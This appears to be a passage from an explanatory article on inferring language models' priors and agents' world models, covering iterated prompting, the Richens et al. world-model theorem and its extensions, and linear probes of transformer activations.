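After enough rounds, the predictions should follow the model's prior. Let h be the predicted lifespan and d the current age. If h is drawn from the prior, then after d is picked, each pair (h, d) has probability p(h) × p(d | h). If the model answers by sampling from its posterior, the pair formed by its new prediction and the same d has probability p(d) × p(h | d), which is equal by Bayes' rule. So once the predictions follow the prior, they keep following it, and chains that start from a different distribution gradually approach it.

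Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 rounds with GPT-4 and found priors similar to those that psychologists had inferred for people. They also tested the method on judgements about causes. The inferred prior predicted further judgements slightly better than a flat prior when a cause produced an effect (typical error 0.19 versus 0.21), but slightly worse when it prevented one (0.27 versus 0.26).

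GPT-4's inferred prior favoured coins that nearly always land the same way. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, suggest that the procedure itself could have produced this result. Suppose the model simply repeats the observed frequency instead of sampling from a posterior. After seeing 7 heads in 10 tosses, it predicts 70 in 100. The researcher then simulates 10 tosses of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time and gets, for example, 8 heads, so the model predicts 80 in 100. The count keeps changing from round to round until it reaches 0 or 10 heads, where it stays, so the results favour coins that always land the same way even though the model has no prior. In this example, the probability of ending at 10 heads is 0.7, the starting frequency.

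Cui and Yu therefore recommend starting chains from different values, because a real prior should emerge from any reasonable starting point. For coins, GPT-4o mini failed this check, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed with an inferred prior centred on a fair coin. For lifespans, all six models tested gave similar results from every starting point.

### Beliefs about several things at once

*Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) extends repeated prompting to sets of related variables. The method starts with a value for every variable, then repeatedly picks one and has the language model fill it in again, given all the others in random order. With a small Llama model, this produced numbers closer to a requested probability distribution than asking for the numbers one at a time.

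The model's answers may not fit any joint distribution. Suppose it gives a robot a 90% chance of being late when the lift is broken and a 10% chance when the lift works. It also gives the lift a 50% chance of being broken, whether or not the robot is late. These answers conflict, because the first two imply that lateness is evidence of a broken lift. If the method updates each variable equally often, it settles on a distribution in which the robot is late 70% of the time when the lift is broken, which is a compromise between the model's answers rather than the 90% it gave.

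In another version, the model is offered a bet that pays 100 dollars if a new value is more plausible than the current one, and it decides whether to buy the bet at a random price of up to 100 dollars. The small model seemed to accept or reject these bets at random. A larger model that reasoned before answering did better.

*Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions* (Cheng, Griffiths and Snell, 2026) uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible answer, which avoids repeated prompting. The researchers gave small Gemma and Llama models random strings of letters and asked how many places along the alphabet someone had shifted each letter. Every shift was equally plausible, but the models had clear preferences. One Gemma model strongly favoured a shift of three, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses that shift.

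The researchers then asked models questions about social groups without giving them enough information to answer. A Gemma model had similar bias scores for disability and religion, but for different reasons. On disability it rarely chose "unknown", while on religion it usually did, and it put more of the remaining probability on the stereotyped answer. Cheng and colleagues stress that such a prior summarises the model's behaviour and is not an object stored in the model. Because the prompts contained no evidence, the method amounted to averaging the models' answer probabilities on a logarithmic scale. These experiments therefore don't show that the method can separate a prior from evidence when a prompt contains both.

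### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

An observer who can set an agent's goals can infer probabilities from its choices without having to guess its utilities. Richens and colleagues use this to prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment.

Suppose an engineer wants to extract the probability that a robot gets up a ramp in one attempt, which is actually 0.7. The engineer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

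- press the left button, then get up the ramp at most k times in 20 attempts;
- press the right button, then get up the ramp more than k times in 20 attempts.

The robot has to commit itself by pressing a button first, so it should choose whichever result is more likely.

| k | Chance of at most k successes | Chance of more than k successes | Best button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.23 | 0.77 | Right |
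| 13 | 0.39 | 0.61 | Right |
| 14 | 0.58 | 0.42 | Left |
| 15 | 0.76 | 0.24 | Left |

The robot switches buttons at 14, so the engineer estimates the probability as 14/20, or 0.70. This is like adjusting a probability wheel until an expert changes their answer. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the full transition model. The engineer needs to see only the robot's choices, not its weights.

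### How accurate is the extracted model?

Real agents sometimes choose the wrong button. Let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate, so that its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a goal for which this holds, and P the true probability of a transition. Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the extracted probability is at most

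√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the ramp, with P = 0.7, the limits are:

| Number of sub-goals | Error if δ is 0.1 | Error if δ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,001 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error for 101 sub-goals and a δ of 0.1 is about 0.005, so the extracted probability could be zero or more than five times too high. An agent could therefore meet this standard without having learned how likely a rare accident is.

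The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and does not choose at random. The world must have finitely many states and fixed transition probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. A robot that could break itself on a staircase would violate the last condition. The result also requires goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at achieving immediate results without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

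In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The average error of the extracted model still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals, roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal length.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. An agent that tossed a fair coin to pick a button would achieve at least half the best possible chance of success without revealing anything. Cifuentes also finds simpler goals that work. The engineer can offer a choice between several successes in a row and a single failure. If the robot prefers three successes to one failure, but one failure to four successes, then

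P³ ≥ 1 − P ≥ P⁴,

which puts P between about 0.68 and 0.72.

The extended theorem also covers agents that can't see the state, even if every state looks the same to them. The goals still refer to the hidden states, but the agent only has to choose the more likely result at the start. It can then move at random and may achieve the goal without ever knowing it. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the hidden transition probabilities.

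### True models and believed models

The main theorem recovers the true probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real world. Finding false beliefs requires a different assumption. Richens and colleagues show that if the agent's plans are nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is inaccurate. If the robot wrongly believes that it gets up the ramp 90% of the time, it switches buttons at 18 instead of 14, and the engineer recovers that false belief.

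This version assumes that the agent has a world model and plans consistently with it. If a robot switches at 18 because it plans badly, the procedure attributes a false belief to it. The main theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses the extracted model to plan, only that the model can be recovered from its choices.

### Reading beliefs from a network's activations

Developers with access to a network can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. In a transformer, each layer reads from and adds to a list of numbers called the residual stream. Researchers can train a probe, usually a linear formula, to calculate a belief state from these numbers.

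*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes a transformer trained only to predict sequences generated by a process with three hidden states. An ideal observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that sum to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For this process, the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear probe of the transformer's residual stream recovered nearly the same fractal.

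*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) describes a more realistic test. The researchers used a process with eight hidden states to steer one language model's writing, then trained a second model, the student, on the text. A linear probe could read the ideal observer's beliefs from the student's activations. But the probe worked almost as well on a control model that had seen the eight states just as often without learning how one leads to the next. The difference in R², the share of the variation the probe explains, was only about 0.08. Enough text from one state makes it fairly clear which state is active, so a model can do well without tracking the changes. The researchers attribute the difference to the student's knowledge of how states follow one another.

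Finding a belief with a probe doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the network's actions change as they would if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that treating such consistency as proof of a world model risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to these changes must already have a causal model. They also point out that researchers usually train probes with known answers, which can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or both. But a probe may find knowledge that an agent's choices don't show because the agent plans badly.

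Training a probe on known answers is a particular problem when the aim is to find mistaken beliefs. In both transformer experiments, the probe's target was the belief of an ideal observer. A tiger agent's activations might contain a count of the sounds from each side, and a probe could calculate the correct probability from those counts. If the agent overestimated its microphone's accuracy, it would open the door too soon, but the probe would still output the correct probability.
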